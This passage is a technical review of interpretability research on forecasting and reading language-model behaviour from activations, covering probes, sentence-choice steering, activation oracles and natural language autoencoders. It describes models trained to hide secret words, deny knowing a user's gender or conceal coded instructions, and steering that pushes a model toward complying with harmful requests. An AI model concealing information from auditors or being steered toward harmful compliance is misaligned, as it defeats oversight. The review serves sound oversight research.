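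The probe's estimates were off by 20 to 30 percentage points on average for the two-option questions and usually by 10 to 20 points for the other behaviours. Part of this error comes from the labels, which are fractions of ten samples. If the true chance is 50%, such a fraction differs from it by about 12 points on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to be off by that much. When Kortukov and colleagues asked only whether the behaviour was more likely than not, the probe was right more than 70% of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

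These averages cover every sentence, including sentences in the final answer, where the behaviour is already visible. They also mix easy prompts with hard ones. Some prompts gave the same outcome in all ten responses, and for those the probe could succeed by recognising the kind of request. Kortukov and colleagues compared the probe with random guessing and with always predicting the dataset's average, neither of which uses the prompt. They did not compare it with a classifier that reads the prompt and the reasoning so far. Comparing sentences from different responses to the same prompt would also help, because the prompt can't explain why one response heads towards refusal and another towards compliance.

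*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared probes on activations with text baselines on a similar task, predicting whether a response will be safe from the reasoning that precedes it. The probes were more reliable than the baselines, which included classifiers for harmful text, a stronger language model and human annotators. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which compares probes with language models that read the reasoning, also describes cases where a model keeps reasoning without revealing an answer that a probe can already decode with confidence. The results of Kortukov and colleagues may therefore reflect information that the text doesn't show, but their baselines can't establish this.

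### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

Researchers often find the direction for a behaviour in a model's activations by comparing responses that show the behaviour with responses that don't. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether such directions also predict the behaviour before it appears. They trained a second linear probe with the same outcomes as labels, but only on states from the final answers, and applied it to the reasoning. It predicted the outcome much worse than the probe trained on all the sentences. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer.

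A probe trained on final answers understandably does poorly on the reasoning that comes before them. A refusal usually contains an apology or a statement that the model can't help, and a probe can get nearly perfect scores by detecting that. Halfway through the reasoning, there may be no such sentence. The text might instead describe what a helpful response would include, which resembles compliance, even though the final answer is a refusal. Training only on finished answers gives the probe no data on how often this kind of text leads to a refusal.

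Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text, and say that the features predicting it "capture the model's intentions". But reasoning and final answers also differ in style, and the second probe was trained on less varied data. A text classifier trained only on final answers would probably do badly on reasoning too, even though it has no access to the model's intentions. The comparison does show that a refusal detector shouldn't be expected to give early warning of a refusal.

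### Steering by choosing sentences

Kortukov and colleagues also used the forecasts to control what the model wrote. At each step, the model generates ten candidate next sentences. Their method runs the model on each candidate, applies a probe to the resulting hidden state, and keeps the sentence with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. This probe is a small neural network, which did slightly better than the linear one. The table shows how often a behaviour occurred in some of their tests.

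| Model and behaviour | Choosing the lowest score | No steering | Choosing the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, taking the smaller immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, complying with harmful requests | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| QwQ-32B, siding with a user in the wrong | 39.8% | 66.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, obeying a hidden instruction | 72.7% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
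| gpt-oss-20b, seeking wealth | 6.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% |

The method can only choose among sentences that the model proposes, so it has little effect when all ten candidates lead to the same outcome. This restriction also protects the quality of the text, because the model itself wrote every sentence. The more usual method adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, which often makes the output incoherent when the vector is large. In tests on the DeepSeek model, adding a vector made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for choosing sentences. Choosing sentences did cause problems in a few settings. When Kortukov and colleagues used it to push gpt-oss-20b towards seeking wealth, they had to discard 18% of the responses for not following the required format. Adding a vector also changed some behaviours more than choosing sentences did, especially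 in the two larger models.

This experiment shows that the probe's scores are useful for control, since choosing sentences with high scores makes the behaviour more likely. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature the probe detects, because the method changes the hidden states only by changing the text. A good enough reader might choose sentences just as well from the text alone. Kortukov and colleagues didn't test this, although such a reader could replace the probe without any other change to the method.

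### An agent's next moves

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, predicted an agent's actions instead of text. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal on a square grid with walls. Before each move, it received the whole current grid as text, reasoned in writing and then chose up, down, left or right.

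The reader predicted the agent's next ten moves from the hidden states at three formatting tokens, either just before or just after the reasoning. It predicted all ten moves at once because Arghal and colleagues wanted it to do as little planning of its own as possible. If it had predicted them one by one, it could have based each move on the previous ones and produced a sensible route from very little information. A sequence of N moves counted as correct only if every move matched what the agent later did.

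The best reader, a two-layer transformer, predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy from the states after the reasoning and 41.5% from those before it. For longer sequences, it was more accurate using the states from before the reasoning, at 7.3% for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. Random guessing among four directions would get a sequence of N moves right 0.25^N of the time, which is about 0.1% for five moves and 0.006% for seven. The reader was therefore more than 70 times as accurate as chance on sequences of five.

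The formula 0.25^N is a poor baseline because it assumes that each move is independent of the one before. An agent heading for a goal rarely turns back and often continues in the same direction. If, for illustration, it repeated its previous move two thirds of the time, a reader that always answered "up" five times, without using any hidden state, would be right 4.9% of the time (0.25 × (2/3)^4). The next table adds a reader that predicts the first move correctly as often as the real reader did before the reasoning, and then always predicts a straight line.

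| Number of moves | Random guessing | First move, then a straight line | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The two-thirds figure is invented, and walls might lower the true rate. But with a plausible amount of repetition, a reader given only the first move could match the measured scores. Arghal and colleagues could have checked this by counting the most common sequences in their training data. The average path was also only 4.93 moves long, so many paths ended before the fifth, sixth or seventh move, and the paper doesn't explain how those were scored. The test set had 300 trajectories, so an accuracy of 7.3% means about 22 successes.

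The prompt shows the whole grid, so it contains everything needed to predict the moves. A simple search program can find a shortest route, and the agent's moves agreed with one 79% to 97% of the time, depending on grid size. Such a program would be a demanding baseline, although it wouldn't always predict the agent's actual choice, because two directions are often equally good. Arghal and colleagues didn't include this baseline. Instead, they checked whether their reader was itself solving the maze, reasoning that if it were, larger readers should do better. The four-layer reader did not consistently beat the two-layer one. This is only mild evidence that the reader wasn't solving the maze, since a larger reader trained on 3,000 trajectories could also do worse by overfitting.

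Other probes in the study suggest a simpler source for the early predictions. Before the model began reasoning, a small neural network could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the hidden states, placing the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. If the goal is up and to the right, that direction is often enough to predict the first move, even if the hidden states encode no plan.

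After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% of squares, while the next move became easier to predict. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the immediate action. But by then the written reasoning usually determines the move, and they note elsewhere that the model's probability for its chosen action is close to 1 at this point. The reader's accuracy of 66.49% is low by comparison, perhaps because the model retrieves the decision from the reasoning through attention and doesn't store it at the three tokens that the reader received.

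The longer sequences are also an odd test of planning because the prompt asks for a single move, and the agent makes the later moves in separate runs after seeing new grids. It does not need to choose five moves in advance. If a hidden state predicts the fifth move, the simplest explanation is that the model tends to follow similar routes from similar positions.

### Forecasting the answer's hidden states

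All these probes need a label chosen in advance. *Context–Answer Metamodels* avoids this by forecasting the hidden states that the model will compute as it answers. For a prompt x and one sampled answer s with T tokens, the target is the average state over the answer:

A(x, s) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

The reader predicts either the mean of A(x, s) over many answers or its whole distribution, using only the states that the model computed while processing the prompt. The main experiments used layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B and up to 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with four sampled answers per prompt.

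A linear map from the last prompt token reached an R² of 0.78, meaning that its mean forecasts explained 78% of the variation between prompts. A neural network that also used states from the rest of the prompt reached 0.87, and it scored 0.73 and 0.68 on two kinds of prompt that it hadn't trained on. The linear map did better with few training prompts but soon stopped improving as more were added, while the neural network kept improving up to the largest training set.

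The forecasts of the whole distribution were less accurate. The best ones ranked prompts well by how much their answers varied, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but overestimated the variation by 30% to 50% on familiar kinds of prompt and by up to 96% on others. These errors matter because monitoring for rare behaviour requires predicting what the model might do in one answer out of a hundred, rather than what it does on average.

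To test whether the forecasts preserve information about behaviour, the paper trained probes to detect things like deception and self-harm content from the states of real answers, then applied them to the forecast states. It compared these probes with a predictor trained to go directly from the prompt's states to the behaviour. Probes on the neural network's forecasts did better in all four groups of behaviours, though sometimes only slightly. The forecast can't add information to the prompt's states, so its advantage probably comes from training data. The direct predictor had only 1,596 labelled prompts to learn from, while the forecaster could also learn from 500,000 unlabelled ones.

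This comparison doesn't show whether the hidden states are needed, because both predictors use them. Another experiment comes closer to a text-only baseline, although the paper presents it as evidence that forecasts transfer between models. It used the states of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model given the same prompts, to forecast the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and of Gemma 4, which is from a different family. The older model has no access to the internals of the other two, so it only provides a rich representation of the same text.

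| Model whose answers the reader forecasts | R² from its own prompt states | R² from Qwen2.5's prompt states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Most of what the forecasts capture is therefore available to another model that has processed the same prompt, as expected if the average state mainly reflects the subject of the answer. The remaining gap of 0.03 to 0.05 could be information specific to the target model, such as its style or its tendency to refuse. It could also arise because Qwen2.5, the older model, processes the prompt less well, or because a model's own states are easier to use for forecasting its later ones. Replacing Qwen2.5 with a stronger model, trained on the same prompts and sampled answers, would show how much of the gap remains.

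## Language models trained to read activations

Researchers have to choose the one question a probe will answer before they train it. A single verbaliser can answer questions about a response's tone, the target model's goal or the next few words, and researchers can also ask it questions its training didn't cover. But it can guess well from a few hints, so how far its answers reflect the activations depends heavily on whether its training rewards reading them or guessing.

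### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a verbaliser to answer questions about responses that the target model had yet to write. Most prompts lead to an ordinary response that leaves little to ask about, so they put an instruction in front of each user message. The instruction might be "Imagine you are a pirate" and the message "What color is the sky?" The response is then "It be blue, matey". One question about it is "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer is "Like a pirate". The training works as follows:

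1. Run the target model on the instruction and the message, and copy its activations at layer 15.
2. Give the verbaliser a prompt that begins with placeholder tokens, and replace their vectors at the lowest layer with the copied activations.
3. Add the question, and train the verbaliser to produce the answer.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and training changes only a small set of added weights. The 16,732 training examples contain instructions for the target model to pursue a goal, adopt a persona or use a piece of information.

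A verbaliser that received the activations at the word "pirate" could simply read the word. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore leave out the instruction's activations and supply only those from the question about the sky. These activations still carry information about the pirate because attention has moved it there from the instruction.

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, responses, questions and answers in the training data, because it followed the instructions more reliably than Llama did. The responses are therefore off-policy, and the verbaliser learns what an instruction implies about a response, which may differ from what Llama would write. The difference hardly matters for an instruction such as "like a pirate", but it could matter for subtler properties.

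In the main test, the target model was told to pretend to be one of 25 scientists while it responded to everyday requests. The verbaliser received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the text of both the messages and the responses. The verbaliser's accuracy at identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. It rose from 12% when the target model and verbaliser had 1 billion parameters to 92% when they had 8 billion.

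However, GPT-4 did not see the instruction, which the target model had processed before the user's messages. Anyone who saw the whole prefix could name the scientist without error. The test shows that a verbaliser can recover an earlier instruction from the activations on later tokens, which is useful to an auditor who can't see the instruction. The test did not measure whether the verbaliser can predict anything the prefix leaves open.

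Pan and colleagues also tested the verbaliser on facts about a named subject, such as the currency of Italy. Its accuracy averaged 70% across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for a transplant without training. But the verbaliser may have decoded "Italy" from the activations and produced "euro" from its own training.

### Putting vectors into a prompt

The Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues extend this approach to more training tasks and more kinds of input. The verbaliser's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, then one question mark per activation as a placeholder, then the question. After the verbaliser's second layer, its own vector h at each placeholder becomes

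h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h and adds it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the rescaling lets the verbaliser accept all of them without further adjustment. It also discards whatever information the length of v carried.

Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector rather than adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, a problem they avoided by using addition.

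The strength of the injection also matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) doubled the weight of the added vector, which raised the oracle's score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85% (higher is better). Natural language autoencoders instead replace the placeholder's embedding with a vector of fixed length. Every run that copied this method on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse, though the researchers did not formally compare the two methods. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method that takes activations from every layer of the target model and inserts them at the corresponding layers of the verbaliser.

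### Three training tasks

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the target model | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification of a text | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" |
| Text before or after the activations | 600,000 | Predict the next ten tokens |

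The first task uses the LatentQA data. The second turns seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions. The third is self-supervised. Its correct answers come from the text itself, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. The oracle receives a single activation in half of these examples and a run of neighbouring activations in the rest. It must predict the text that came before in half of the examples and the text that came after in the others. The text to predict never overlaps with the tokens the activations came from.

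About 300,000 examples train the oracle on the prediction test this report describes, except that the target model did not write the text. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from a collection of chat logs.

Training the oracle to predict nearby text also improved its answers to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B. One contained only the first two tasks, and in the other, 60% of the examples were for predicting nearby text. The oracle trained on the second set did better on most evaluations, even though that set had far fewer question-answering examples.

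### What the oracles recovered

In the main evaluations, researchers ask each oracle about things that they trained into a model and that the model's input does not mention. They trained the oracle on the activations of an ordinary model, then used it on altered copies of that model without further training. The oracle could not have learned the added facts from its own training, so the results are a good test of privileged information.

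On the models trained to hint at a secret word, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models had learned to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it, and the oracle identified the gender about 97% of the time. A third model received coded instructions and kept them secret. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions and the best earlier internal method recovered 52%, but having the model complete a sentence about its secret worked better than either.

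Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the invented-biography test of Li and colleagues with 100 people, whose foods, sports and countries they shuffled so that a name gave no clue. For example, the target model read "My name is Maria Silva" and the oracle had to name her favourite food. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time on average, compared with 5% for a verbaliser with no training. The altered open models scored 80% or more when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what those models knew. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

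The Claude oracle trained on predicting earlier text but not later text. It differed from the other oracles in several more ways, including how the researchers injected the vectors and how many weights they trained, so its higher score can't be attributed to the choice of earlier text. Its result does show that an oracle can learn to recover facts trained into a model without practice at predicting later text.

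The oracles could also detect tendencies that a model had learned. The researchers took altered copies of a model that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They gave the original and an altered copy the same harmless request for a joke, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An auditing agent then used the oracle's descriptions of the differences to guess what the copy had learned. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, meaning it usually identified the subject, and an earlier method did equally well. An oracle's baseline for normal behaviour seems to depend on the model it was trained on, since Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle trained on a misbehaving model is poor at detecting the same misbehaviour in other models.

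These results show that activations carry information about a model's weights and that a verbaliser can put some of it into words. It is harder to establish whether the target model had also inferred what the verbaliser reports. Anthropic's summary of the work describes a model that represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might infer this itself from those facts.

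### A bottleneck of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make a verbaliser's answers easier to check by limiting what it receives. Their system has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a verbaliser, sees only the list and has to predict text or answer a question. For an activation a, the encoder computes

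a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

The matrix W_enc scores the activation against 32,768 concepts, and b adjusts each score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector for the decoder.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text, cutting each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two pieces. The encoder receives the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third, with the usual next-token loss. As in the transplants of Pal and colleagues, the decoder sees the true earlier tokens of the piece it is predicting, so it can predict many of the later ones from those alone. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

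The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't prepare an answer and has to produce a list of concepts that is useful for many questions. People can also inspect the list. A separate automated procedure describes each concept from the texts that activate it most, so the descriptions don't depend on the decoder's answers.

Huang and colleagues used this to check one of the decoder's answers. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety. But when they asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. That description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts too. Counting how often that happens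 would show whether the concept supports the decoder's answer.

The evidence is better for a second case, Llama's frequent error of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. In about 30% of such cases, the decoder's output described the model as considering times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects these errors, which is causal evidence that those neurons contribute to them.

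The bottleneck also loses information. Huang and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways, collected activations from the prompts, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a story about a dream, the decoder named the harmful act 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. When the request was scattered over a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score. Removing it also helped in a test where the prompt contained a secret hint to a maths problem and the decoder had to report that the model was using the hint.

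In both experiments the answer was in the prompt. The decoder was useful because the target model often failed to report the answer when asked, but the decoder did not have to predict anything beyond the text. The bottleneck also doesn't prevent text inversion, in which the decoder recovers the prefix from the activations and answers from that. The decoder can receive up to 256 active concepts (16 for each of 16 tokens), and some of their descriptions refer to particular words, such as "purse" or "jeans".

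### Web text and the target model's own text

When the text comes from a web page, the target model's predictions help an oracle only to the extent that they match what the author wrote. Bauer and colleagues argue that an oracle can therefore do well by inferring the earlier text and continuing it, without learning much about what the target model is computing. When the target model writes the continuation, its activations should be a better guide because they are part of the computation that produces the words. Auditors also mostly want to use oracles on text that the target model wrote.

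The researchers replaced the web text with text generated by the target model and found only a minor improvement on AObench, their collection of tests for oracles. The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of this change, because the new questions they had added to the training data also used the target model's text. In a similar experiment, Huang and colleagues trained their decoder to match the target model's probabilities for the next token instead of the token in the web text, and the results were slightly worse.

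The gain may be small because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model. If it recovers the prefix from the activations, it can use its own weights to continue the text much as the target model would. This shortcut is more effective when the target model wrote the text. Training on activations from many altered copies of the target model would make the shortcut less effective, because the verbaliser's own continuation would often be wrong. Bauer and colleagues list such training as future work, but for the purpose of improving comparisons between models.

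Newer training data combines the two kinds of text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trains its model to predict web text in 37.5% of the examples, responses written without reasoning in 20%, and the next step of a chain of thought in 5%. The remaining 37.5% are questions about the user.

### Questions about reasoning not yet written

Bauer and colleagues had a larger effect by changing the questions. They thought that many LatentQA questions asked for details that activations were unlikely to hold, which would teach an oracle to guess or to give vague answers. Their replacement uses the target model's own reasoning:

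1. The target model writes a chain of thought.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits it into an earlier and a later part.
3. Claude writes a question about the later part that is hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but that its activations could plausibly answer.
4. The oracle receives activations from the earlier part and learns to give the answer.

If the earlier part ends with "That can't be right", a question might ask which mistake the model is about to correct. The text doesn't identify the mistake, but the model may already have computed the mismatch that led it to write the sentence. Replacing LatentQA with these questions, and changing nothing else, improved scores across AObench and made the oracle's answers more specific.

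The procedure relies on Claude's judgement in two places, one of which is deciding which questions are hard to answer from the earlier text. If the weights are fixed, the activations can't contain more information about the later part than the earlier text does, so "hard to answer from the text" can only mean hard for a reader of limited ability. Claude's opinion of what is hard can't replace training a text-only reader on the same questions and removing those it answers correctly.

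Claude also can't tell from the text whether the answer was already determined when the earlier part ended. If the target model could still have produced a different answer, the recorded one is partly due to chance, and training on it teaches the oracle to state a guess as fact. Researchers could filter out such cases by having the target model rewrite the later part several times, as Kortukov and colleagues did, and keeping only the questions whose answer stays the same.

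### When the loss falls but the answers don't improve

Predicting nearby text also appeals to researchers because the loss keeps falling as training continues. But an oracle can lower its loss by getting better at predicting common phrases and punctuation, which may not help it answer questions. Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their evaluations within the first tenth of training.

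*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports in its workshop abstract that giving the oracle activations from several layers reduced its training loss but did not substantially improve its results on other tests. One comparison in the paper found a further gain from using five neighbouring layers, mostly on comparisons between models, but choosing a single layer at about 65% of the model's depth gave most of the benefit.

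Huang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their decoder kept getting better at predicting web text, but the quality of the encoder's concepts levelled off between 72 and 144 million training tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the activations rather than predict text, eventually produced concepts that were easier to interpret. Researchers therefore can't use the loss on the prediction task to judge how well a verbaliser will answer other questions, although Karvonen and colleagues found that training on the task helps.

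### How far to trust an answer

An oracle produces an answer whether or not the activations contain one. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers are often too vague to check and that oracles invent details when asked to be specific. A simple safeguard is to sample several answers to the same question and accept only those that recur. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they required at least 80% agreement among ten samples, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold. The filter therefore rejected more than half of the correct answers.

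*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the same task. The experiments used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 trials for each oracle and method. One method measures agreement among 20 samples. Another asks the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A third, forced choice, supplies the 20 possible words and compares the probabilities that the oracle gives them.

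The last two columns of the table give the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

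The oracles' stated confidence did not help identify right answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was less reliable as an estimate of the probability that an answer was right. At the standard sampling temperature, it differed from the true accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better temperature.

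Forced choice also shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the oracle failed to extract the information. Most wrong free answers were words like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. Even when none of the 20 samples contained the secret word, the oracle picked it in forced choice about one time in four, compared with one in twenty for random guessing. Bauer and colleagues saw the same problem with yes-or-no questions. An oracle that tended to answer "No" was right only 50% of the time about whether a response was flattering the user, but ranking responses by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" put flattering responses above others 83% of the time. Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown aim doesn't have.

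Disagreement among the oracle's samples means something different when the question is about the continuation. A secret word is fixed, so disagreement about it reflects the oracle's uncertainty. But if the target model would answer "tea" in 70% of its responses and "coffee" in the rest, a perfect oracle's samples should be split in the same proportion. Rejecting its answers because they disagree would discard correct forecasts. To evaluate such an oracle, researchers would have to compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution of many continuations from the target model.

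Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as giving the same guess whatever the activations contain. AObench partly checks for this by supplying activations from the same tokens in different contexts and testing whether the oracle's answer changes.

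## Explanations produced without labelled answers

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. An auditor trying to find out what a model represents at some point in a text usually doesn't have those answers. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that doesn't need them. One model describes an activation in words, and the description scores well if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The scoring doesn't compare the description with what the target model writes next, although descriptions often read like forecasts of it.

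### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies activations, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and outputs a vector. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

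L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is a description that the verbaliser wrote for h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always answered h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If always answering h̄ gave an average error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

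The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because the error can't pass back through a choice of words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions. The trained autoencoders reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8.

A description could allow a good rebuild without being insightful, because the verbaliser could invent a private code or recover the text from the activation and copy it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But copying the last few words can be enough to get much of the reward. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B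 on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that received the activations from 12 neighbouring tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text. Descriptions from the standard version, which receives a single activation, repeated about three.

### A warm start made of forecasts

A fresh copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so it writes nonsense when given one. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and writes a short analysis of each. The verbaliser learns to produce the analysis from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an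 FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

Claude writes these analyses in response to a prompt that begins "A language model needs to predict what text comes next". Claude must list the four or five features that matter most for this prediction, including which tokens to expect. One snippet about Korean history broke off at "in the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the text had to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty" and would probably then include dialogue from a cabinet meeting.

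Claude had only the text, so its analysis predicts what comes next from the text alone. The verbaliser learns to write such predictions before reinforcement learning begins, and it still writes them afterwards. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the text is a list of music genres, and the description ends with a prediction of another genre such as "electronica". The target model may already have been computing the next genre, but the verbaliser may also have recognised a list and described it in the form it had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases and say that they did not study them carefully.

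*How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the warm start matters. In one experiment, every analysis ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. In another experiment, Claude filled its analyses with false statements.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after training |
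|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analyses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False analyses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although a judge model rated claims from one as true about ten times as often as claims from the other. Training lowered the ordinary autoencoder's share of true claims, which was 21% after the warm start. One likely reason for the similar reconstruction is that most of the information used to rebuild an activation comes from the paragraph about the final token. When the warm start used only that paragraph of each analysis, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) still reached 0.67.

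Training therefore removes words that don't help the reconstructor, but it doesn't reward the helpful ones for being true. Forecasts probably help, because "expecting another genre" indicates that the text is partway through a list of genres. Such forecasts could remain after training even if the target model had computed nothing beyond its next token.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judge model received the text and four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens, then scored the descriptions' claims about both. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but using it only for a short final phase made their claims about the text substantially more accurate. The accuracy measure excludes claims about the continuation, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts also improved.

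### What the evaluations measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions grow more informative during training, using five evaluations with known answers in which a grader has to work out a fact from the descriptions alone. In some, the fact is a trait of the user, such as gender or occupation. In another, the target model is given about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square either always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the grader has to work out which.

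Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, but some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The descriptions already contained most of what the grader needed after the warm start, when the verbaliser had only learned to imitate summaries of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations. They use the scores to compare autoencoders and don't claim that reading activations is the best way to get the answers.

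The black-square evaluation tests for information about the prefix, since anyone who knows the answers to the questions can see what the square marks. Bazzani and Mossing changed it to test for information about behaviour, using a square that marks the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. The square influenced Qwen3-8B if the model picks the marked option but answers correctly when the square is absent, and did not if the model gives the same wrong answer either way. A judge has to decide which case occurred using a description of the activation at the last square.

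Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised the scores. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood's audit of two released autoencoders, likewise found that descriptions can include an influence but not whether it changed the outcome.

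Bazzani and Mossing got a more favourable result when they asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. The model was almost always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. This suggests that the descriptions make some information easier to use, but Claude's analyses may have taught the verbaliser to comment on such details. A fairer comparison would train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of analysis directly from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained relevant information that Qwen3-8B failed to use.

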